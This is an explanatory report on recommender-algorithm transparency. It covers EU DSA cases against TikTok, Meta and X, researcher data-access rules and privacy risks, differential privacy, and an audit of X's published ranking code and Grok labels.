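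The button lowers the diet video's score, but the diet video still comes first. TikTok could reverse the order by making the deduction larger than 0.17. It could also stop counting viewing time, which would leave the diet video at −0.08 and the cookery video at 0.03. The Commission has suggested the second change, along with controls that are easier to find.

Officials said at a briefing that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

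One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which is good evidence that a regulator can detect a harmful pattern without the formula. Choosing a remedy is harder without the formula, because the same pattern could come from a small deduction, as in the example, or from an early selection step that passes the ranking model little except diet videos. In the second case, dropping viewing time from the final score would do very little.

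TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The public has no good way to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot design around them, and the public can't see the evidence file that TikTok can examine.

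TikTok's published risk report helps regulators and auditors only a little. In the 2025 edition, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm people and describes "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

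The report's risk ratings are also hard to check. TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category of "online engagement risks" and claims that its measures reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. As evidence, it cites the removal of videos that broke its rules on subjects such as suicide and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals does not show whether dispersion works.

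TikTok may well have better evidence. According to an internal review cited by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. The Commission can ask for such results under Article 40(3), but a member of the public cannot.

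### Instagram and Facebook

The Commission's preliminary findings on Meta, of 10 July 2026, resemble the February findings on TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) alleges that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night and how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to make the recommender systems "less engagement-oriented".

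The Commission used Meta's internal data and documents, but its announcement does not quote them or identify the ranking signals it wants changed. Readers therefore learn less about Meta's ranking than about TikTok's. Meta's system card for Instagram omits the signals' weights, so it doesn't help readers work out what "less engagement-oriented" would mean in practice.

Meta can examine the evidence and reply in writing before any decision. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on both apps continues and is more likely to produce claims about how the ranking works.

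### China's register of algorithms

China's regulator also receives more detail than the public does. The country's 2022 rules require platforms to publish the basic principles of their recommendations. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and the text the company intends to publish.

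The Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including the one that personalises Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Each entry in the public register names the company, the product, the type of algorithm and its main use, and includes the company's short description of how it works. The register does not include the company's self-assessment, the weights or the code. A Douyin user therefore gets something closer to a brief version of Meta's system card than to an inspection report.

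The Chinese regulator receives a description of the algorithm by default, while the European Commission receives a description of the risks and must request any further information. A register like China's would be a useful addition to European law because it would show which systems exist. But the same Chinese rules require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". The authority that inspects the feeds therefore also influences what they promote, and the public entries contain too little detail for users to see how it uses that influence.

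### Whether regulators can know on the public's behalf

A regulator could check a feed's ranking in confidence and the public could rely on the result, just as diners rely on a hygiene inspector to read a restaurant kitchen's records. Some scholars call this arrangement "qualified transparency".

The TikTok case shows the advantages of inspection by regulators. Very few users could have analysed 20,000 videos with a team of psychiatrists, and none could have demanded the internal documents. The Commission has also begun to enforce the duty to describe rankings to the public. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein, which cover whether Shein discloses its main ranking parameters (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

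Inspection is slow. The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024, and officials spent two and a half years developing their testing tools. The Commission has yet to issue a final decision on TikTok's ranking. The tools should make later cases faster, but a user deciding whether to keep using an app can't wait years for a decision.

Political pressure is another problem. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have its fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The DSA requires national regulators to act with "complete independence" (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter IV*). But the Commission leads the largest cases, and it negotiates with the US over tariffs. Its spokesperson said nothing in relations with Washington would change "because of a DSA case".

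Despite the pressure, the Commission has continued to bring cases, including the one against Meta. It has not made a finding on X's ranking, possibly because the investigation is difficult, X has complied, or the Commission is reluctant to provoke a dispute. People who cannot see the case file cannot tell which explanation is correct.

A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Regulators depend on platforms to explain complicated systems, and staff may hope to work for those platforms later. The Commission's accusations against TikTok and Meta are some evidence that it has not been captured. But capture would show mostly in the cases a regulator never opens, and outsiders would need independent information about the feeds to notice those.

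Auditors do not solve this problem, because an audit firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid a negative conclusion. The rules on fees and rotation reduce this incentive without removing it. It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and for the platform to pay. Article 72 already lets the Commission appoint outside experts and auditors, but such appointments do not replace the yearly audit that the platform arranges.

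Inspection is a good reason not to publish everything, especially trained models and personal data, but the public still needs enough information to check both the regulator and the platform. For TikTok, this could include how many similar videos the dispersion system allows in a row and how much the "not interested" button reduces similar videos. Neither figure would reveal the Commission's test methods or TikTok's code.

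Lawmakers need this evidence too. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Members of the European Parliament will have to decide whether to support it, but most of the evidence behind it is in a confidential file.

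## Raw data, researcher access and the privacy objection

To check the Commission's claims about TikTok, independent researchers would need records of what the app showed to whom. The ranking rule alone would not be enough, because it gives different results on different data. In the earlier example with a reply worth 5, post B scored 0.19 and post A scored 0.15. Suppose the predictions for a second viewer are the same, except that her chance of replying to B is 0.01 instead of 0.03. B then scores 0.09, and A ranks first.

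A rule that never mentions race or politics can still treat groups very differently, and nobody can measure the difference by reading the rule. Some proposals therefore include access to raw data inputs, meaning the viewing histories and interaction logs used to rank content. The logs also record the results of earlier rankings, since what someone saw and did yesterday helps determine what she sees today. Vermont lawmakers have also addressed inputs.

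### Four levels of detail

A request for "the data" can mean several things, and the DSA does not define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. The main possible meanings differ greatly in usefulness and risk.

| | Example | What it can show | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
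| Input categories | "Engagement history" | What kinds of data the platform uses | Almost none |
| Aggregate counts | Total views of self-harm videos last month | Scale, and differences between large groups | Low, unless a group is very small |
| A user's own data | One person's viewing history | How the platform treated that person | Exposes the user if it leaks, and may include messages or comments from others |
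| Person-level logs | Every post shown to each of a million users | Repetition, bias and effects over time | High, even without names |

Suppose a platform reports that people watched self-harm videos a million times last month. A million people might have seen one video each, or 10,000 people might have seen 100 each. The total is the same, but the second possibility is much more worrying because the Commission's case against TikTok is about repetition. A platform could publish a better total, such as the number of people who saw more than 50 of these videos, but somebody would first have to think to ask for it, and researchers often don't know which total matters until they have explored the logs.

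Users can request their own data under the GDPR and give it to researchers, a practice known as data donation. This does not require the platform's approval, but the donors are volunteers, and a sample of a few hundred may include nobody who fell into the pattern a researcher wants to study.

### What a viewing history reveals

The privacy objection is strongest against person-level logs. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used Facebook likes to distinguish white from African American users. They also distinguished gay from straight men in 88 per cent of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. A viewing log is more revealing than a list of likes because it includes videos about a symptom, a debt or a divorce that someone watched twice at 2 a.m. but would never have liked where friends could see.

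Inferences from such a log can also be wrong. Someone who watches videos about dementia may have it, or may be caring for a parent who does. The European Data Protection Board's concerns about recommender systems include the accuracy of inferences and the large-scale processing of sensitive data.

Removing names does not solve the problem. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could identify that subscriber's record 99 per cent of the time, even if two of the eight ratings were wrong. A woman who had not come out as a lesbian sued Netflix over the release, and the company dropped plans for a second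 contest.

People's tastes vary so much that a handful of choices is almost unique to one person. A feed log records far more choices than a list of film ratings, so it is much easier to match to a person. A colleague who remembers a few videos someone shared at work might be able to find the rest of that person's history.

One person's consent does not cover the other people in their data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people, over 300 for every person who installed the app. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on election campaigns.

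The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, and platforms have cited user privacy ever since when refusing data to researchers. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Kogan was an academic at a respected university. But he obtained the data through an interface that Facebook had built for app developers, and nobody checked his commercial ties or stored the data securely. The scandal therefore supports supervising researchers more than excluding them.

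### Publishing counts with noise

Platforms can reduce the risk from aggregate counts by adding random noise before they publish. The best-developed method, **differential privacy**, limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Formally, for every possible result,

**P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)**

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people more. If ε is 1, the presence of one person can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had watched a video could therefore be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the published count.

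For a simple count, a platform can do this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. Suppose a platform counts each viewer of a video once. One person can change the count by 1, so with ε = 1 the scale is 1, and the noise falls between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time.

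An error of 3 is negligible for a video with a million viewers. But for a group of three people who all watched it, the published number would usually fall between 0 and 6, so a reader couldn't tell whether all of them had watched or none. This uncertainty protects the three people, but it also makes the count useless for studying them.

A more detailed release needs more noise. If each person can appear in up to 50 counts, and the platform wants the same protection for the whole release, the noise scale rises to 50. The error in each count is then usually no more than 150, which is still tiny for a million viewers but is 15 per cent for a group of 1,000. If the platform published the same count many times with fresh noise, people could average the noise away, so it has to divide a fixed allowance of ε among everything it publishes.

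Differential privacy therefore works well for questions about whole countries or age groups, but poorly for studying rabbit holes, because these may affect only a few people in each town and researchers need to follow the same person from day to day.

Social Science One tried this approach on a very large scale. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced the partnership with Facebook in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An academic commission would choose the researchers, independent foundations would pay them, and Facebook would supply the data without a right to approve the findings. Facebook then struggled to release data without exposing users' private information, and by August 2019 the funders were threatening to withdraw.

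The main dataset arrived in February 2020, with differential privacy applied to its counts. It covered about 38 million web links and recorded how many people had viewed, clicked and shared each one, broken down by characteristics such as age and country. Researchers could use it to study, for example, whether older people shared more false news, but not to follow individual users.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it gave researchers had accidentally left out about half its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian media researcher, had noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report. Researchers who had only the finished counts could not see whom the company had omitted, and some had already worked on the data for more than a year. The noise added to protect privacy did not cause the error.

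### The European route for vetted researchers

The DSA relies more on controlling who sees the data. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to a very large platform's unpublished data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the procedure and entered into force on 29 October 2025.

The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request go well beyond anything in Article 27. They include person-level logs of the content each user saw and how the user responded, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform compares two versions of a feature. A general notice omits these logs and test results.

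The researcher first has to consider whether public data would be enough. If not, they can consult the catalogues that platforms must publish of the data they hold, and may also request data the catalogues don't list. The catalogues are of limited help so far. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 lecture in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and superficial.

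The researcher then applies through an online portal. Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists. Applicants must

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who is paying for the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. need the data, and the period of access, for their purpose;
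6. study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
7. publish the results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Coimisiún na Meán, has 80 working days to decide on a researcher's application, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. Researchers may apply through their own country's regulator, but its assessment is only advisory.

If the regulator approves access, it also decides how the researcher will see the data. For sensitive logs, it can require a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. The operator must give each researcher a separate identity, show them only the approved data and record what they do. The delegated regulation allows the platform to run the environment itself. A third party would usually be a better host, because the platform could learn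 from those records what the researchers suspect.

The regulator then sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a date for access, and publishes a summary of the request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. Users' privacy is not a separate ground, because the regulator has already weighed it in setting the conditions of access. The platform, which has the most to lose from the research, therefore does not have the final say on whether privacy forbids it. Commercial reasons may justify tighter conditions, but they do not automatically entitle a platform to refuse.

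The regulator has another 15 days to respond. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which must start within 20 working days of the request and end within 40 more. The platform pays for the mediation, and the outcome does not bind the regulator. If each step took the maximum time, a dispute could last about 33 weeks from the application, not counting any extension or lawsuit.

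Once researchers have access, the platform must provide documentation such as codebooks and changelogs. A changelog could supply the dated record of ranking changes that Gauthier and colleagues lacked, though only to approved researchers. The platform cannot restrict which analysis software researchers use.

These safeguards would probably have stopped Kogan. His commercial connection would have disqualified him, a regulator would have asked why he needed data on people's friends, and a secure environment would have made it much harder to pass the data on. Some risk remains, because researchers make mistakes and hackers break into secure systems. Researchers also do not need consent from the people in the logs. Under the regulation, they are expected to rely on the GDPR's grounds for work in the public interest or for legitimate interests. This is reasonable for research on elections or self-harm.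 Asking millions of users for consent would be impractical, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

### The first applications

Early results suggest that the vetting is strict. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened, as they recount in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not deliver reliably, and for non-public material such as reports of offending content and TikTok's internal rules for moderators.

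Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not shown that it could keep the data secure or that it needed all the data it requested. It also had not proved that its members worked at universities, because its documents were in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. TikTok had no part in the decision, since a platform receives a request only after the regulator approves it.

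Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. But they also warn that a secure environment may prevent reviewers from examining the data behind a paper, making it harder for other scientists to check the results.

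National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cited a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained any data. Weller told her audience on 16 September that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. Almost eleven months after the portal opened, the procedure had protected users' privacy but produced no public evidence about feeds.

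### Privacy as a pretext

Critics suspect that platforms invoke privacy mainly to avoid scrutiny. The best-known case concerns the Ad Observatory, a New York University project led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The project therefore recorded details of how advertisers targeted people that Facebook's public ad archive did not fully show.

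Facebook told the researchers in October 2020 to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its other research tools. The company said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that Facebook had disabled the accounts to protect privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion in that settlement after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

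The researchers replied that the only people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names and advertisements Facebook already published. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

Facebook soon acknowledged that the settlement had not required the block. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, still wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 5 August, two days after Facebook disabled the accounts. He wrote that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a "pretext". Platforms have good reason to be wary of browser extensions, which can steal data. But the regulator in charge of the settlement rejected Facebook's legal reason, and the people Facebook claimed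 to protect were mostly buyers of political advertising.

Platforms also closed official channels. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access to its research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. The DSA offers researchers a simpler route to data that anyone can already see on a service. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform and need not belong to a research organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

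The Commission's first fine under the DSA tested this provision. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had read the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and prohibited them from collecting public posts themselves. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not restrict research through pricing or reject researchers because of their affiliation or location.

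X had argued that its data was confidential. Bekavac and Palmieri answer that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. These sales make it hard to believe that X withheld the same data from researchers to protect its users. They do not prove that the data is harmless, since a company may sell data it ought to protect.

Platforms that give researchers access can still leave out much of the data. Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, saved everything the apps sent to those accounts, and then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool covers only Instagram accounts with enough followers, which alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts. Within weeks, between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its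 rules. The share was about twice as high for political posts.

Privacy is a good reason for some of these gaps. A person with 200 followers may not expect researchers to collect her posts, and someone who deletes a post usually wants it gone. But TikTok's research tool supplies only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser, and Instagram's supplies 100 of 236. The missing items include moderation labels and flags for posts that the platform has pushed down the feed. These mostly describe the company's decisions, so protecting users is a weak reason to withhold them from researchers.

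In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and "appropriate volumes of data", but did not define "appropriate". It will also state that its terms do not forbid these researchers to scrape public data (collect it by automated means). Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has not promised to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

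The European Board for Digital Services considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission has since clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. An auditor who checks only for an application form, a waived fee and revised terms could pass a tool that omits half of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with the posts that appear in users' feeds, as they did for Instagram and TikTok.

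## What X's published code reveals

Logs of what people saw on X would not explain why its software chose those posts. Campaigners who want an explanation often demand that platforms "publish the algorithm". X has voluntarily published large parts of its algorithm, so its releases show how much outsiders can learn from the code.

### The releases and the promised updates

X, then called Twitter, first put ranking code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, wrote that anyone could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The political scientist Solomon Messing saw no sign that the code was fake, but described it as highly redacted and incomplete. Fortune (2023) quoted the technology executive Anil Dash, who called the release "a political declaration in the form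 of a GitHub repo".

Musk also said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and the public code would keep up with substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to that repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. If the algorithm changed every 48 hours, it changed about 400 times between those two updates.

In January 2026 X opened a second repository with rewritten code. PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a programmer's guide by nisalrenuja (2026), dates the first release to 20 January and a major update to 15 May, more than 16 weeks later. Another followed on 13 August. X therefore made three large releases in seven months, a great improvement on the older repository but fewer than the eight due under Musk's timetable.

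| Release | Ranking weights | Working trained model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In an accompanying document | Not included |
| September 2025 | All set to 0.0 | Not included |
| January 2026 | Withheld "for security reasons" | Not included |
| August 2026 | Included | Not included, but the code that trains it is |

Researchers criticized the January version in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, could not reproduce X's recommendations because the trained model was missing. Another researcher wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the surrounding code.

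### How the auditors read 615,000 lines

The most thorough study so far is the code audit that Bekavac and Mayer, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, published in November 2026. They examined the September 2025 version of X's older repository. They did not analyse the newer repository because it appeared after they had begun work and X's help pages still referred to the older one.

The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading it from the first line to the last would take far too long, and would still miss the weights, thresholds and language-model instructions that X left out. The auditors therefore worked backwards from the finished timeline:

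1. They listed the components that X described as new or active, such as its use of the Grok language model.
2. They started with the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component.
3. They checked whether the current feed actually uses the component, and set it aside if not.
4. They traced each piece of information the component uses to its source.
5. They classified the component and recorded every place where the trail left the published code.

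X left parts of its 2023 system in the repository, although the 2025 feed no longer used them. This old code refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the third step could have accused X of hiding filters that it no longer ran.

For the remaining components, the audit uses four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
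|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X runs it with | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | That the code calls another system, and what it gets back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
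| IV: opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

### One reply on its way to a feed

The auditors illustrate the classes with a reply by someone who pays for X's blue tick, which could be shown to a viewer who does not follow that person. Twitter used the tick to mark accounts it had verified as authentic and notable. X now sells it as part of a subscription.

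The software first has to find the reply. It gathers some 1,700 candidate posts for a feed, using about 35 sources to search for posts from strangers. Outside settings determine which sources run and how many posts each contributes. The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have already seen it or a duplicate of it. These rules are in class I, so anyone can read exactly how they work.

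Next, the software attaches information to the reply, including the author's paid status and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. A ranking model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the software multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds the results. The release includes neither the model nor the weights.

The code then reduces the result twice. By default it multiplies a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by another 0.75 if it is a reply:

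**0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625**

A reply with a score of 0.20 would therefore drop to 0.1125. It would need an initial score about 1.8 times as high as that of an ordinary post from an account the viewer follows to tie with it. X can override both defaults, so this calculation shows how the reductions combine, but their sizes in the live feed may have been different. Antipov reports that the August release gives the same 0.75 for posts from strangers, which suggests that that default was at least realistic.

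If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the app mixes the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts. One of these is a row of videos from a product whose code X did not publish.

### Why a weight of zero reveals so little

The 2025 code contains 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0. These values are placeholders that X replaces with other numbers when the system runs. If X ranked posts with the zeros, every post would score zero.

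The code does limit the values that each weight can take. The five weights for the time someone spends on a post can only be zero or positive, and three others, including the weight for reports, can only be zero or negative. The other 22 can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000. For most predictions, a reader cannot tell from these limits whether a higher probability helps or hurts a post, or by how much. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to tell ordinary users more than this, since a notice must at least give reasons for the criteria's relative importance.

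X had been more open in 2023. Messing found weights in a document that accompanied the code. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much. The March 2023 code also showed that X was selling an advantage in the ranking, because it multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Quadrupling a post's score does not mean quadrupling its views, which depend on whether it overtakes other posts. The higher score could move a post from fortieth place to first, or do nothing for one that was already at the top or too far behind to catch up.

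Those multipliers were gone by 2025, but the ranking model still takes the author's paid status as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether it raises or lowers a post's score. They cite the European consumer organisation BEUC, which argues that posts boosted by a subscription should be labelled as advertisements. Whether that argument applies to X today depends partly on how the model weighs paid status, and X has not published the model.

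The audit found 13 such dead ends in code that the feed uses.

| Type of gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Models and scores | The Navi model; an alternative model called Phoenix; the service that scores how well posts match a viewer's interests; the data and settings behind reputation scores |
| Grok | The system that produces its labels; the definitions of the labels; the identities of its topic categories |
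| Lists and products kept elsewhere | Who or what selects evergreen posts; how the index of evergreen videos is filled; how X assigns verification marks other than the blue tick; the video product |
| Settings | The values of the 30 weights; the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix, the evergreen routes and some logging on or off |

If the routes for the evergreen list are active, a person or system at X chooses posts for extra distribution by criteria that users never see. Bekavac and Mayer think such a selection would plausibly count among the main parameters that Article 27 requires platforms to describe. The routes are switched off in the public code, so it remains unclear whether X makes such a selection.

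### What Grok adds

The 2023 release included a program for detecting abusive posts. X withheld the trained weights and the data but published the program's structure and the eight categories it used, so a researcher who later obtained the model would have known how to examine it. By 2025 X had added Grok, which can attach 13 labels and other pieces of information to a post. These include whether the post is spam or low quality, and a score for "slop", a slang term for worthless AI-generated material.

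The release doesn't define any of these terms. A spam filter, for example, is a few readable lines that only remove posts Grok has already labeled as spam. Someone whose post disappears would need to know what Grok was told to look for and how often it makes mistakes, but the code contains neither. A label's name is also weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer cite Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" of websites included the BBC and the Associated Press.

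Language models can also give different answers to the same question. X's system labels each post once and stores the label. An auditor who later ran the same model on the same post might get a different label, but that would not show whether the original was a mistake. Auditors therefore need the stored labels as well as the instructions and the model.

The most sensitive label classifies a post as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer commented in the code that it "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the rest of the release that used it.

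The auditors found that the system can count how many left, right and neutral posts it has shown each viewer and store the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. Turning it on would give X a record of each person's political reading, which could reveal something about their views. The auditors consider this close to processing the kind of sensitive personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Other X systems, whose code is not public, could also read the posts' political labels.

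The published ranking code does not support the suspicion that X demotes posts because Grok has labelled them left-wing. It also does not rule out political bias, because a model that predicts replies and likes can favour one side without using political labels. Bekavac and Mayer could not test X's model.

### What would fill the gaps

The auditors want X to publish the instructions, training goals and error rates for each of Grok's labels; the values of all settings, including those X uses in experiments; a list of which code the live feed uses; and versions that change when the live system changes. Until X does, researchers can use the 13 dead ends as a list of what to request under Article 40 of the DSA.

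X published many of the settings for its newer system on 13 August, three months before the audit appeared. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov lists the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
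| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 | 40 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

Comparing the table with the 2023 figures shows how much the public could learn from a dated series of releases. A predicted reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and is worth 10 now, so X appears to have reduced its preference for posts that start conversations or arguments. The comparison is rough because the two systems predict different sets of actions and may estimate the chance of a reply differently.

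The code also shows adjustments that would not appear in a table of weights. Each further post by the same author loses half its score, down to a minimum of a quarter of the original. A scheme for newcomers can lift posts with few views to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, although some of its settings vary between experimental groups. Posts with certain safety labels remain visible to an author's followers but no longer reach strangers, which explains why someone might suddenly lose all but their regular audience.

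Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X said it wanted people to find out for themselves whether it was limiting their reach. X began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some regular posters can download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts in the past month. Danny Mekić went to court for this kind of information. He would probably have learned from the page within weeks that a label existed, though a monthly summary may not identify the post that caused it.

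The August release still leaves out the parameter values X uses in Phoenix, now its main ranking model, and the instructions for the language model that labels posts. An outsider can run a small version of the ranker on invented data, but can't work out what X would show a particular person.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Even if X released all its code, outsiders would have to take its word that its servers run the same code. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app used it. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that academics whom X has not named saw the ranking code before the August release. Such advance review is useful, but it does not show what code X's servers run afterwards.

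Outsiders can test a few simple rules on their own. If a test account kept receiving ranked posts more than 48 hours old in the main part of the feed, the published age limit would be wrong or incomplete. Most of the system is harder to check this way. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) explains the difficulty for chatbots. A company can produce a given pattern of answers by training a model to give them, or by adjusting a different model's answers before anyone sees them. Camargo proves that the two methods can, in principle, produce identical answers, so the answers alone cannot reveal which one the company used.

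A feed raises the same problem. In the earlier example, post A ranked first either because replies had a lower weight or because a later step cut post B's score. Someone who sees A ranked first can't tell which happened, and X could publish accurate weights and still leave out the later cut.

Cryptography offers a partial solution called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. X could publish a fingerprint of its trained model, a short code computed from the model that would no longer match if X changed it. Whenever X had to justify a score, it would produce a proof that the model with this fingerprint, given certain inputs, results in that score. An auditor could check the proof quickly without seeing the model or the viewer's history.

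Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois and colleagues presented such a system, ZKML, in 2024. They used it to produce proofs for the type of ranking model that Twitter described in its 2023 release, so the idea is technically feasible.

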